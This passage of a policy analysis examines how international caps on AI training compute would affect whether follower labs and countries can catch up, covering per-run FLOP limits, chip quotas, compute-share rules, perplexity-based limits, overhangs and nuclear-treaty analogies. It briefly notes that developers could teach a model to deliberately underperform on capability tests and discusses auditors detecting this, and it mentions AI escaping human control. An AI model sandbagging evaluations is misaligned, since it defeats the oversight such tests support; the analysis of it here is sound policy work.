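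Chips also wear out. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips typically last only a few years, so a leader would have to keep buying new ones to maintain its advantage in inference.

Followers may also have models from before the cap, since many of the largest are free to download. Under MIRI's draft, followers could train these models further within the same limits as the leaders. A newcomer could start with the best open model from before the cap instead of training a new one with the most compute the cap allows. If open models trail the frontier by six to nine months and effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year, the newcomer would begin about four to seven times behind in effective compute. In the worked example, which leaves out open models, it begins 500 times behind. The smaller gap depends on companies continuing to publish strong models until the cap begins, and they might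 stop if they expected those models to become irreplaceable.

Stealing models would also become more rewarding. Today, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year or so because its developer trains a better one. Under a cap, it could remain among the best in the world for much longer.

Most followers could pay to use a leader's old model. A laboratory in Seoul could use the leader's commercial AI assistant for its own research, which would reduce the leader's advantage in finding better algorithms. The leader could still charge high prices, forbid customers to train competing models, keep its best system for its own staff or refuse to sell in some countries, as Anthropic does in China. Scher and colleagues suggest that members of the agreement could also bar non-members from renting chips and using AI models over the internet. A state outside the agreement might then have only open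 or stolen models to work with.

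## How the type of ceiling affects catch-up

How much a leader gains from its large stock of chips depends on what the ceiling limits. Both main drafts limit the FLOP used in each training run. A treaty could instead limit a country's chips, the share of a company's computing that goes into making better models, or how capable the models can be.

To compare these limits, take a leader with 1.6 million H100 equivalents and a follower with 100,000. IFP estimates this 16-to-1 ratio between the top American and Chinese laboratories. Suppose each normally uses half its chips for research and training, and could put all of that half into a single 90-day run at 25 per cent utilisation. Real developers put much less into one run, but that wouldn't change the ratio.

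| Limit on both developers | Research chips (leader / follower) | Largest 90-day run in FLOP (leader / follower) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 / 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 / 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 10^24 FLOP per run | 800,000 / 50,000 | 10^24 / 10^24 |
| Chip stocks frozen | 800,000 / 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 / 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 chips each | 50,000 / 50,000 | 9.6 × 10^25 / 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 5% of chips for capability research | 80,000 / 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 / 9.6 × 10^24 |
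| Fixed score on a capability measure | 800,000 / 50,000 | Whatever each needs to reach the score |

### A limit on each training run

MIRI's agreement is the clearest example of a per-run limit. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, calls the agreement's 10^24 FLOP ceiling the "Strict Threshold". Under this ceiling, the leader's and follower's largest new runs would be the same size, but in 90 days the leader could do about 1,500 of them and the follower 96.

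A per-run limit doesn't have to be that low to help the follower. At 10^26 FLOP, the follower in the example could train a model almost as large as the leader's, and the limit would hardly restrict the follower. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the leader's largest run would still be five times the follower's.

The leader can use its other chips to run models, and Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on where that inference happens. If it mostly serves customers, open-weight models become somewhat less important, presumably because a follower that downloads one still needs chips to run it for long enough on each problem. If it is used inside the laboratory in a more complicated training process, the leader can use extra chips to make better models without exceeding the limit on any training run.

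### A limit on chips

A limit on total chips could remove the follower's disadvantage or make it permanent, depending on how negotiators set the quotas. Equal quotas would remove it, but the leader would have to give up 15 of every 16 chips. Freezing everyone's stock would preserve the ratio, and MIRI's proposed limits on chip production come close to that.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting states import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI, instead of setting a numerical cap. A late entrant that met the standard could buy as many chips as it could afford, while one that refused would have to make its own or rely on its ageing stock. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. A middle power could then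 share in a frontier model without building one alone.

National quotas would also favour countries that pool their chips. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15 per cent of the world's AI compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national effort. The leading American company has only 15 to 20 per cent, because American compute is spread over several companies. So although the United States has five times as much compute as China, its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's.

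Negotiators would have to decide whose quota a rented chip counts towards. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. If quotas followed a chip's location, a Chinese company's rented chips in Malaysia would count towards Malaysia's quota.

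American export controls already work as a chip limit that binds only one side. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, IFP estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If the 16-to-1 ratio includes both sources, losing both would raise it to about 29 to 1. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that the company will train its Hunyuan models more slowly. Chip limits can also change which followers survive. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles, whereas DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have neither the stockpiles nor other businesses to support them.

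### A limit on the share of compute for capability research

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in August by members of the AI Futures Project, proposes requiring each AI company to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares. The proposal is for the United States, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think an international agreement could work in much the same way.

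In IFP's looser version, governments would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to other work, such as inference and new applications, if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold.

If the 5 per cent limit constrained both developers in the example, each would have a tenth of its former research compute and the ratio would still be 16 to 1. The leader could also raise its allowance by buying more chips and finding customers for them. A newcomer would struggle to do this because, to use 5,000 chips for capability research, it would have to run 70,000 for outside customers, who might prefer the leader's model. Unless the rules exempted small companies, a share limit could keep out a late entrant that could easily afford the research.

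The publication rule would help followers more than the limit itself would. Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety research would incidentally advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them directly. In the example, that equals the work of 80,000 chips for the leader and 5,000 for the follower, and each could read the other's results. If both could use the results equally well, the leader would benefit from the research of 165,000 chips and the follower from that of 90,000. The ratio would fall from 16 to less than 2, although the leader could still train a model 16 times as large. Companies could keep some details secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, but auditors would make sure they published any progress on capabilities. Under an international agreement, the team would have everyone publish all AI research.

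Under an alternative in the same proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If the rule bound only the leader, a follower nine months behind could do its research with models about as good as those the leader was allowed to use. If the rule bound both companies and each used its own models, the leader's research models would stay nine months ahead.

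### A limit on measured capability

Under a capability limit, every developer would have to stop at the same level, however much compute it had. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go past a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

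Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that appears in scaling laws. As Raschka explains, it is the exponential of that loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports the loss itself, measured on OpenAI's internal code, and calls it log-perplexity. The table assumes natural logarithms, as is usual.

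| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he did not specify how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it.

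Suppose developers set the limit at 0.70 and the leader has a 16-fold compute advantage, worth 13 months. The leader would probably reach the limit first, and a follower working alone would reach it about 13 months later. Copying the leader might halve that delay. Their models would then be equal by this measure until developers agreed to raise the limit. Under a per-run compute limit, by contrast, a leader with better algorithms could keep pulling ahead.

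Reaching the permitted score would still cost the follower more than the leader. If the leader's methods were three times as efficient, the follower would need three times as much compute. The leader might also reach the score with a smaller model, which would be cheaper to run for customers. Better algorithms would keep lowering the cost for both but could not raise the permitted score, as with the performance ceiling in Pilz and colleagues' model.

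Perplexity is only a partial measure of capability, though. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from post-training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would let the leader use its 16-fold advantage to improve both, so the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover them.

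Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it used OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. They could exclude text resembling the test from training, or teach a model to underperform. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking the company's research records. They also want governments to measure capability, but mainly to decide how strict the limits on compute shares should be.

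### If only the leader slows down

A global cap might begin as a rule in one country. In December 2026, ChinaTalk analysed what would happen if the United States slowed its own companies, either by restricting their compute and use of automated research or by making them delay releases. It concluded that the restrictions would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it, and that delaying releases would probably preserve or even widen its true lead.

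The argument about restrictions depends on how compute converts to time. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so giving up a large share of compute costs fewer months than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months without copying, then

lead in months = 13 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(16)

Sixteen is two doublings of four, or four doublings in all, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months.

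| Research compute the leader gives up | Ratio that remains | Lead without copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 | 6.5 months |
| Nine-tenths | 1.6 | 2.2 months |

A company that halved its compute for capability research would therefore lose a little over three months of its lead. If it cut that research from half its total compute to the 5 per cent that Lifland and colleagues suggest, a reduction of nine-tenths, it would lose almost 11 months. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore plausible for moderate restrictions but much less certain for strict ones. If China first lost all its rented and smuggled chips, the leader would keep a lead of about five months after the nine-tenths cut.

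The formula also treats the cut as a one-time setback. With fewer experiments, the leader would probably find better algorithms more slowly, and that loss would grow while the restriction lasted. Followers, however, would have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

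The argument for delaying releases is that Chinese laboratories catch up partly by copying public American models. ChinaTalk puts the true American lead at about nine months, but the newest public American model is only about seven months ahead of the Chinese ones. If American companies waited another six months to release models, that public lead would shrink to about one month, and Chinese laboratories would have little to learn from the public models. Their lag might then grow towards the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk thinks it would be without any help. Meanwhile, the models on sale in the two countries would look almost equal. American companies would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

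It is still unclear whether the United States would accept a smaller lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer.

### When a cap ends

A follower that catches up under a cap may fall behind again when the cap ends. If governments lifted the 10^24 FLOP limit in the example, the leader could use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train a model over the next 90 days, while the follower could use 9.6 × 10^25. The leader would match the follower's 90-day total in less than six days.

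AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this unused ability to improve quickly an overhang. An overhang matters only if the cap ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can then return to roughly where they would have been without the cap. A cap could end because a law expired, a court struck it down or a government became alarmed by a rival's progress.

How much of its old lead the leader would recover is uncertain. If developers resumed scaling up their training runs at the former rate, the leader would not make up the time it spent at the ceiling, so followers would keep the ground they had gained. If developers could jump straight to the largest runs their chips allowed, the leader would recover most of its advantage. AI Impacts expects something in between, since a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 the year before. Lost revenue, investment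 and user data would also make a full recovery less likely.

The largest overhang would come from limits that let companies keep buying chips but not use them to improve models. Lifland and colleagues call such chips "dry tinder" and worry that capabilities could advance extremely fast once an international agreement broke down. A limit on chip production would leave the leader with far fewer chips to redirect, because it would first have to build them.

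If a cap collapsed, the company that jumped ahead might not be the one that led before. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but that their AI laboratories use only around half of what the two companies own. The rest goes to cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 20 to 30 per cent between them at the end of 2025. After a collapse, Google could move chips from its other businesses into training, whereas OpenAI would have fewer to move.

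A follower might also break the cap in secret. In three months, the follower in the example could use its 50,000 research chips to train a model about a hundred times larger than the rules allowed. If the leader found out, it could respond with far more compute, so its idle chips might deter cheating. But those chips would not help immediately if the leader's staff had not done a large training run for years.

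AI Impacts suggests replacing a ceiling that ends abruptly with one that rises gradually. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and rose tenfold each year, the follower could keep training at the ceiling for almost two years with the chips it already had. After that, it would have to buy more chips to keep up.

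## The objection that a cap freezes today's leaders in place

Any of these ceilings could apply equally to every developer and still favour whoever was ahead when it began. This objection became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the AI industry to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers Amodei's company, Anthropic, one of the two that dominate the frontier.

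Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks narrow agreements, such as bans on certain dangerous uses, would be much easier to reach than a broad slowdown, because each side could gain so much by breaking a slowdown agreement. He does not propose a fixed limit on training compute, so the reactions to his essay are only indirect evidence of how governments would receive a compute cap, but they show how a follower responds when a leader asks for restraint.

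### Why Amodei wants to keep the lead

Besides a slower pace, Amodei asks for stricter limits on chip exports and action against distillation. He wants to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible", as quoted in The Brussels Times. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons. The first is that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks, meaning that their AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended, while American companies are carefully preventing this. The second is that if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

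Amodei also thinks the lead limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects could overtake American companies that slowed by more than their lead. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but the American lead is only about seven to nine months. The 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants to lock in would be about long enough. The company also expects a lead of that size to help it engage with Chinese experts on safety.

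This reasoning assumes that each month of slowing shortens the lead by a month. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the lead usually shrinks by less than that, so the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China. If so, democracies could slow down with the lead they already have.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the military danger without showing it. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, engineers and supply chains to produce drones. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei's argument partly avoids this, because he treats loss of control and military domination as alternatives. His confidence in American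 companies is harder to defend, because the incident that helped persuade him to call for a slowdown happened at OpenAI, and he acknowledges similar, less severe ones at Anthropic.

A very large lead could also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they expected the United States to gain a lasting advantage.

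### China's response

China's government rejected the essay within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" and, in a passage Alberto quotes, accused its author of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

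Stan points out that the Commerce Ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. President Trump had rejected the idea too, calling efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead.

Chinese technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang objected in Global Times that Amodei wants China's cooperation while also restricting its access to chips, computing power and models, and openly hopes to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the same paper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, told The Korea Times that Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington denies it advanced compute.

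These complaints are mostly about combining a slowdown with export controls, so they would apply less to a cap without export controls. How much the controls matter under a cap depends on how high the cap is, since they would leave a Chinese company enough chips for a training run at 10^24 FLOP but perhaps not for one at 10^26.

The Brussels Times describes a reason for China to refuse a cap even if it came without export controls. A slowdown that bound both China and the United States would "freeze the race while the American lead still exists", just as China's own advantages were becoming clearer. China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and can connect data centres to the grid with less political resistance. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data-centre projects worth $130 billion. American models' share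 of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to models from many companies, fell from around 70 to 30 per cent in a year. However, much of OpenRouter's traffic goes to cheap models, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

China's advantage in electricity would take time to matter, because Chinese companies are short of chips. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. To catch up in five years, the Chinese laboratories would need an annual growth factor about 1.74 times the American one. If American compute tripled each year, Chinese compute would have to grow 5.2-fold each year. A cap in 2026 would therefore probably not stop China just before it overtook the United States, unless Chinese chip production was about to grow extremely fast.

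A low cap on training would also leave most of China's electricity advantage intact. A 90-day run at 10^24 FLOP needs 520 H100s, which would draw less than a megawatt at the power use of xAI's first data centre, about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. China would need its extra power for inference, which the cap would not restrict. The objection applies much more strongly to a limit on chip production, because China could then have the electricity for new data centres without being allowed enough chips to fill them.

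### States outside the two leading powers

Many other governments could be bound by rules they had little part in writing. Kumari, writing in an Indian newspaper, warns that if access to chips and advanced models comes to depend on alliances, other countries may have to work within systems shaped by Washington and Beijing. She cites a White House figure that 74 per cent of the world's compute is in the United States.

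Europe has had little influence so far despite its wealth and its AI law. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed slower AI development on 16 September 2026, and eight EU members supported a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. The Brussels Times reports that neither had any effect on the Trump–Xi summit later that month, where Europe had no seat. Xi repeated that AI must remain under human control but did not agree to slow its development.

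Developing countries have mainly asked for access. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that AI governance should ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. China's premier, Li Qiang, made a similar appeal in July 2025 when he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. WAICO came into being on 29 July 2026 as an intergovernmental body focused on open models and the Global South. In the view of The Brussels Times, it also serves China's commercial interests, since countries that adopt Chinese models become customers for Chinese technology.

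These statements are about access to AI in general, not a training cap. Many developing countries could afford to train new models at 10^24 FLOP, but the cap would also end the supply of larger open models. Kumari cites figures showing that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of the previous year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A government that expects to download its models rather than train them might lose more from a low cap than it gained.

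The complaint about having no say is well founded under MIRI's draft. A laboratory in India or Brazil would need American and Chinese approval for any significant run, while its own government would have no comparable power over American or Chinese runs. Negotiators could keep the same cap and have an international body approve runs instead, though the two leading powers might then be less willing to join.

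### Rivals of the leading firms

A leading company may also want regulation that makes it harder for others to catch up. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is asking for a slower race while Anthropic is winning it, has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to go public. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to win favourable rules. LeCun thinks such rules would limit competition from open models.

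The companies' positions partly match their interests. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which is trying to catch up, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, resisted it. But xAI is hardly a secure leader, so self-interest doesn't explain every position.

Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. His main objection is to letting the industry regulate itself, so his argument supports limits that governments set and enforce.

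A leading firm's interest in a cap would depend on what happened to its existing models. It could keep selling them under MIRI's draft but would lose them under Miotti's. If a leader supported only the version that protected its models, its critics would have good reason to be suspicious.

Permits could also protect incumbents. A large laboratory already employs security staff, lawyers and people who deal with auditors, while a newcomer would have to hire them before its first significant run. This cost would matter most under a low ceiling. Spending $1 million on compliance would add nearly a third to the cost of a $3.4 million run, but only about 0.3% to the cost of a $340 million run at 10^26 FLOP.

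### Whether the gap would grow without a cap

Supporters of a cap can reply that followers might fall further behind without one. Leaders have so far used cheaper computation to train larger models, and rising investment has kept them ahead. The reply is convincing for followers whose compute grows more slowly than the frontier's. The young company in the earlier example increased its training compute 2.1-fold each year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Without a cap, the gap would widen by a further factor of 13 in three years, whereas under a cap at 10^26 FLOP the company would reach the ceiling in about the same time.

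The reply is weaker for China. Its laboratories have stayed about seven months behind their American rivals on average, with far less compute. That lag may have started to grow in late 2026, but a few months of evidence cannot establish a trend. If Chinese leaders expect to stay within a year of the frontier and eventually overtake it, they may prefer continued competition to a limit that stops both sides. A South Korean or Brazilian government that expects to fall further behind every year has more to gain from the same limit.

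How much a cap would help followers also depends on how the gap is measured. If performance has diminishing returns to compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, followers may eventually come close to leaders on many tasks even without a treaty. A cap would then help them mainly in the years before that happened, and on long tasks or direct contests in which small differences persist.

### Whether a cap binds leaders first

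A ceiling stops only those who could otherwise go above it, so it seems to cost the leaders most. How far this is true depends on the ceiling's height and on the treatment of old models:

| Design of the cap | Late entrant | Chinese laboratories | American laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, old models allowed | Can train at the limit but not match the old models | Must train smaller new models than before, keep their old ones | Must train far smaller new models, keep the largest old ones |
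| 10^24 FLOP, old models banned | Can train at the limit and faces no older, larger rivals | Lose their best models | Lose their best models |
| 10^26 FLOP, old models allowed | Must find about $340 million per run | Can train much larger models if they have the chips | Give up only the very largest runs |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would restrict the nearest followers almost as soon as the leaders. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so DeepSeek could not legally repeat a run it had already done. Only late entrants would keep all their current options. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a Chinese company could train a model with about 30 times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 before reaching the limit.

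If old models stay legal, leaders give up future growth but keep the models they have already built. This matters most if the treaty also slows algorithmic research. If algorithms keep improving quickly, new models overtake the old ones within a few years. But if MIRI's research ban stopped nearly all progress, the critics would be right that the cap keeps today's leaders in place.

Some rules apply only to leaders. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed audits and other duties for developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A late entrant could train a large model without meeting either financial test, which weakens the objection that these duties would shut newcomers out. A global cap could not exempt small companies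 in the same way, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company trains it. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, and unless the government used that power, the duties would do little to hold leaders back.

### Whether shared danger and compensation make it fair

If a very capable AI system escaped human control, it could harm people in every country, including those with no AI industry. A state might therefore accept an unequal cap because the cap would make it safer. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on what everyone could lose than on what each should gain. He thinks calling China a "grave danger" makes such an agreement less likely.

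Some evidence suggests that Chinese policymakers share the concern. Singer, Elmgren and Guest find in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination. In February 2025 it launched a network of research institutions to represent it in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. The network's leaders include a former vice minister of foreign affairs and an adviser to China's State Council. But the network did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

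Chinese security officials also worry about foreign use of AI against China, which a cap might not reduce. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system. He wrote that certain countries and organisations could already find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. A state that fears such uses has a reason to want equally good systems of its own. A cap that left American companies with the strongest existing models would preserve the threat Chen described, even if it made an uncontrollable future system less likely.

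Shared danger is therefore a reason to have some limit, but it does not settle who should bear the burden. A leader that says the risk is extreme could show it is sincere by giving up more, for example by withdrawing its largest models. It could also compensate followers with access to those models or to computing power, which the next section examines. Such access would help a state less if it mainly wants independence, because the leader could later withdraw it.

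### Comparisons with nuclear treaties

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) openly divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to negotiate towards disarmament, though all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons more than fifty years later.

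Like the NPT, a cap that exempts existing models would reward whoever acted before a certain date. But it would let every member train new models of the same size, whereas the NPT forbids most members to have even one bomb. The exemption would also apply to models rather than states, so anyone who had downloaded a large open model before the cap could keep using it. And old AI models lose their commercial and military value once new models overtake them, whereas a bomb from 1967 stays dangerous even after someone invents a better one.

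In other ways, followers would give up more under a cap than under the NPT. Most states had no plans to build nuclear weapons, and they could still use nuclear reactors. Large AI models have many civilian uses, so a state that gave up the right to train them could lose income as well as military power. Nearly every state has joined the NPT despite its inequality, but fewer might accept an unequal limit on a general-purpose technology.

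India refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. A state that rejected a low compute cap for the same reason could train models far above the cap with a moderate stock of chips. China is one of the NPT's privileged states and would also help run MIRI's draft agreement, so the middle powers would be in India's position.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 2025 paper discussed earlier, borrows the treaty's name but divides states by whether an agency has certified their regulation, regardless of what they had built before. A late entrant could therefore qualify through its own conduct, which India could not do under the NPT because of the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The late entrant would still start with fewer chips than the leaders and would depend on the agency to apply the same standard to everyone.

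According to Falcucci, Amodei refers to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their 1972 interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States with 1,054. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology. Over the following decade, both countries added thousands of warheads. A cap on training compute has a similar weakness, because developers would have a strong incentive to get more performance out of each permitted FLOP.

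The United States and the Soviet Union could accept unequal numbers of missiles because each could still destroy the other, so a few hundred extra brought little advantage. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI works the same way. China could accept a freeze if a seven-month lead gave the United States no decisive military advantage. But if such a lead were decisive, as Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead implies, China would have the same reason to refuse a cap as Amodei has for wanting the United States to stay ahead.

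## Letting followers catch up without spreading dangerous models

Followers would have more reason to accept a cap if they expected to catch up under it. But helping more developers reach the cap also increases the number who can train the most dangerous model it permits. Suppose each developer at the cap has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster through accident, theft or deliberate misuse. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 5 per cent with five developers and 63 per cent with a hundred. The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the developers' risks are independent.

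If no model below the cap were dangerous, it would not matter how many developers reached the cap. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expected models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, but this would become less certain every year as algorithms improved. If efficiency triples annually, a fixed cap permits ten times the effective compute after 2.1 years and a hundred times after 4.2. A tenfold increase takes five years at the 1.57-fold annual rate for public methods and data, and 15 months at a sixfold rate.

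If training efficiency tripled every year, then after 5.7 years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match an old model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If computing power per dollar also grew 1.4-fold a year, that run would then cost about $500,000, compared with $3.4 million in August 2026. Followers would have caught up with the old frontier, but any university department with a good grant could have too.

### Lowering the cap each year

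Governments could respond by lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut the cap to a third every year to hold capability steady. Because chips also get cheaper, the cost of a training run at the cap would fall faster than the cap itself, by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The table starts from a cap of 10^26 FLOP, where cost keeps out the most followers.

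| Years | Fixed cap: effective compute (FLOP) | Fixed cap: cost of a run | Falling cap: limit (FLOP) | Falling cap: cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $340 million | 10^26 | $340 million |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | $243 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | $81 million |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | $173 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $19 million |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | $124 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^28 | $63 million | 4.1 × 10^23 | $260,000 |

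A company that can spend $34 million on a run would reach the fixed cap after nearly seven years and the falling cap after 19 months. It would reach the falling cap sooner only because that cap drops over time. After 19 months, it could train the same model under either cap, because its money would buy the same number of FLOP. From then on, its models could keep improving under the fixed cap but not under the falling one. Under the falling cap, it would still gain on the leaders' new models, since those would have stopped improving too, but never on their grandfathered ones.

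A falling cap also hurts followers whose methods improve slowly. If governments cut the cap threefold a year to match the leaders' progress, a follower relying on public methods and data that improve 1.57-fold a year would lose nearly half its effective compute every year, and the best model it could legally train would get steadily worse.

Governments would also have to choose how fast to lower the cap without knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency was improving. If they cut the cap threefold a year, the effective compute allowed under it would rise 32-fold in five years if efficiency grew sixfold a year, but fall 25-fold if efficiency grew only 1.57-fold a year. Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body would test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to see how fast algorithms were improving. Its director could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the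 United States and China would both have to agree to keep it there.

Eventually, the limit would become too low to enforce. If it were cut threefold each year, the threshold for MIRI's ban would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years, when a run at the limit would cost around $8,000. Inspectors would also have to track ever smaller groups of chips. Under the draft, people could keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, but after two and a half years of threefold annual progress, a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, while groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They expect that any monitoring system that isn't draconian would last only a few years at this rate, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

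### MIRI's restrictions on research and chips

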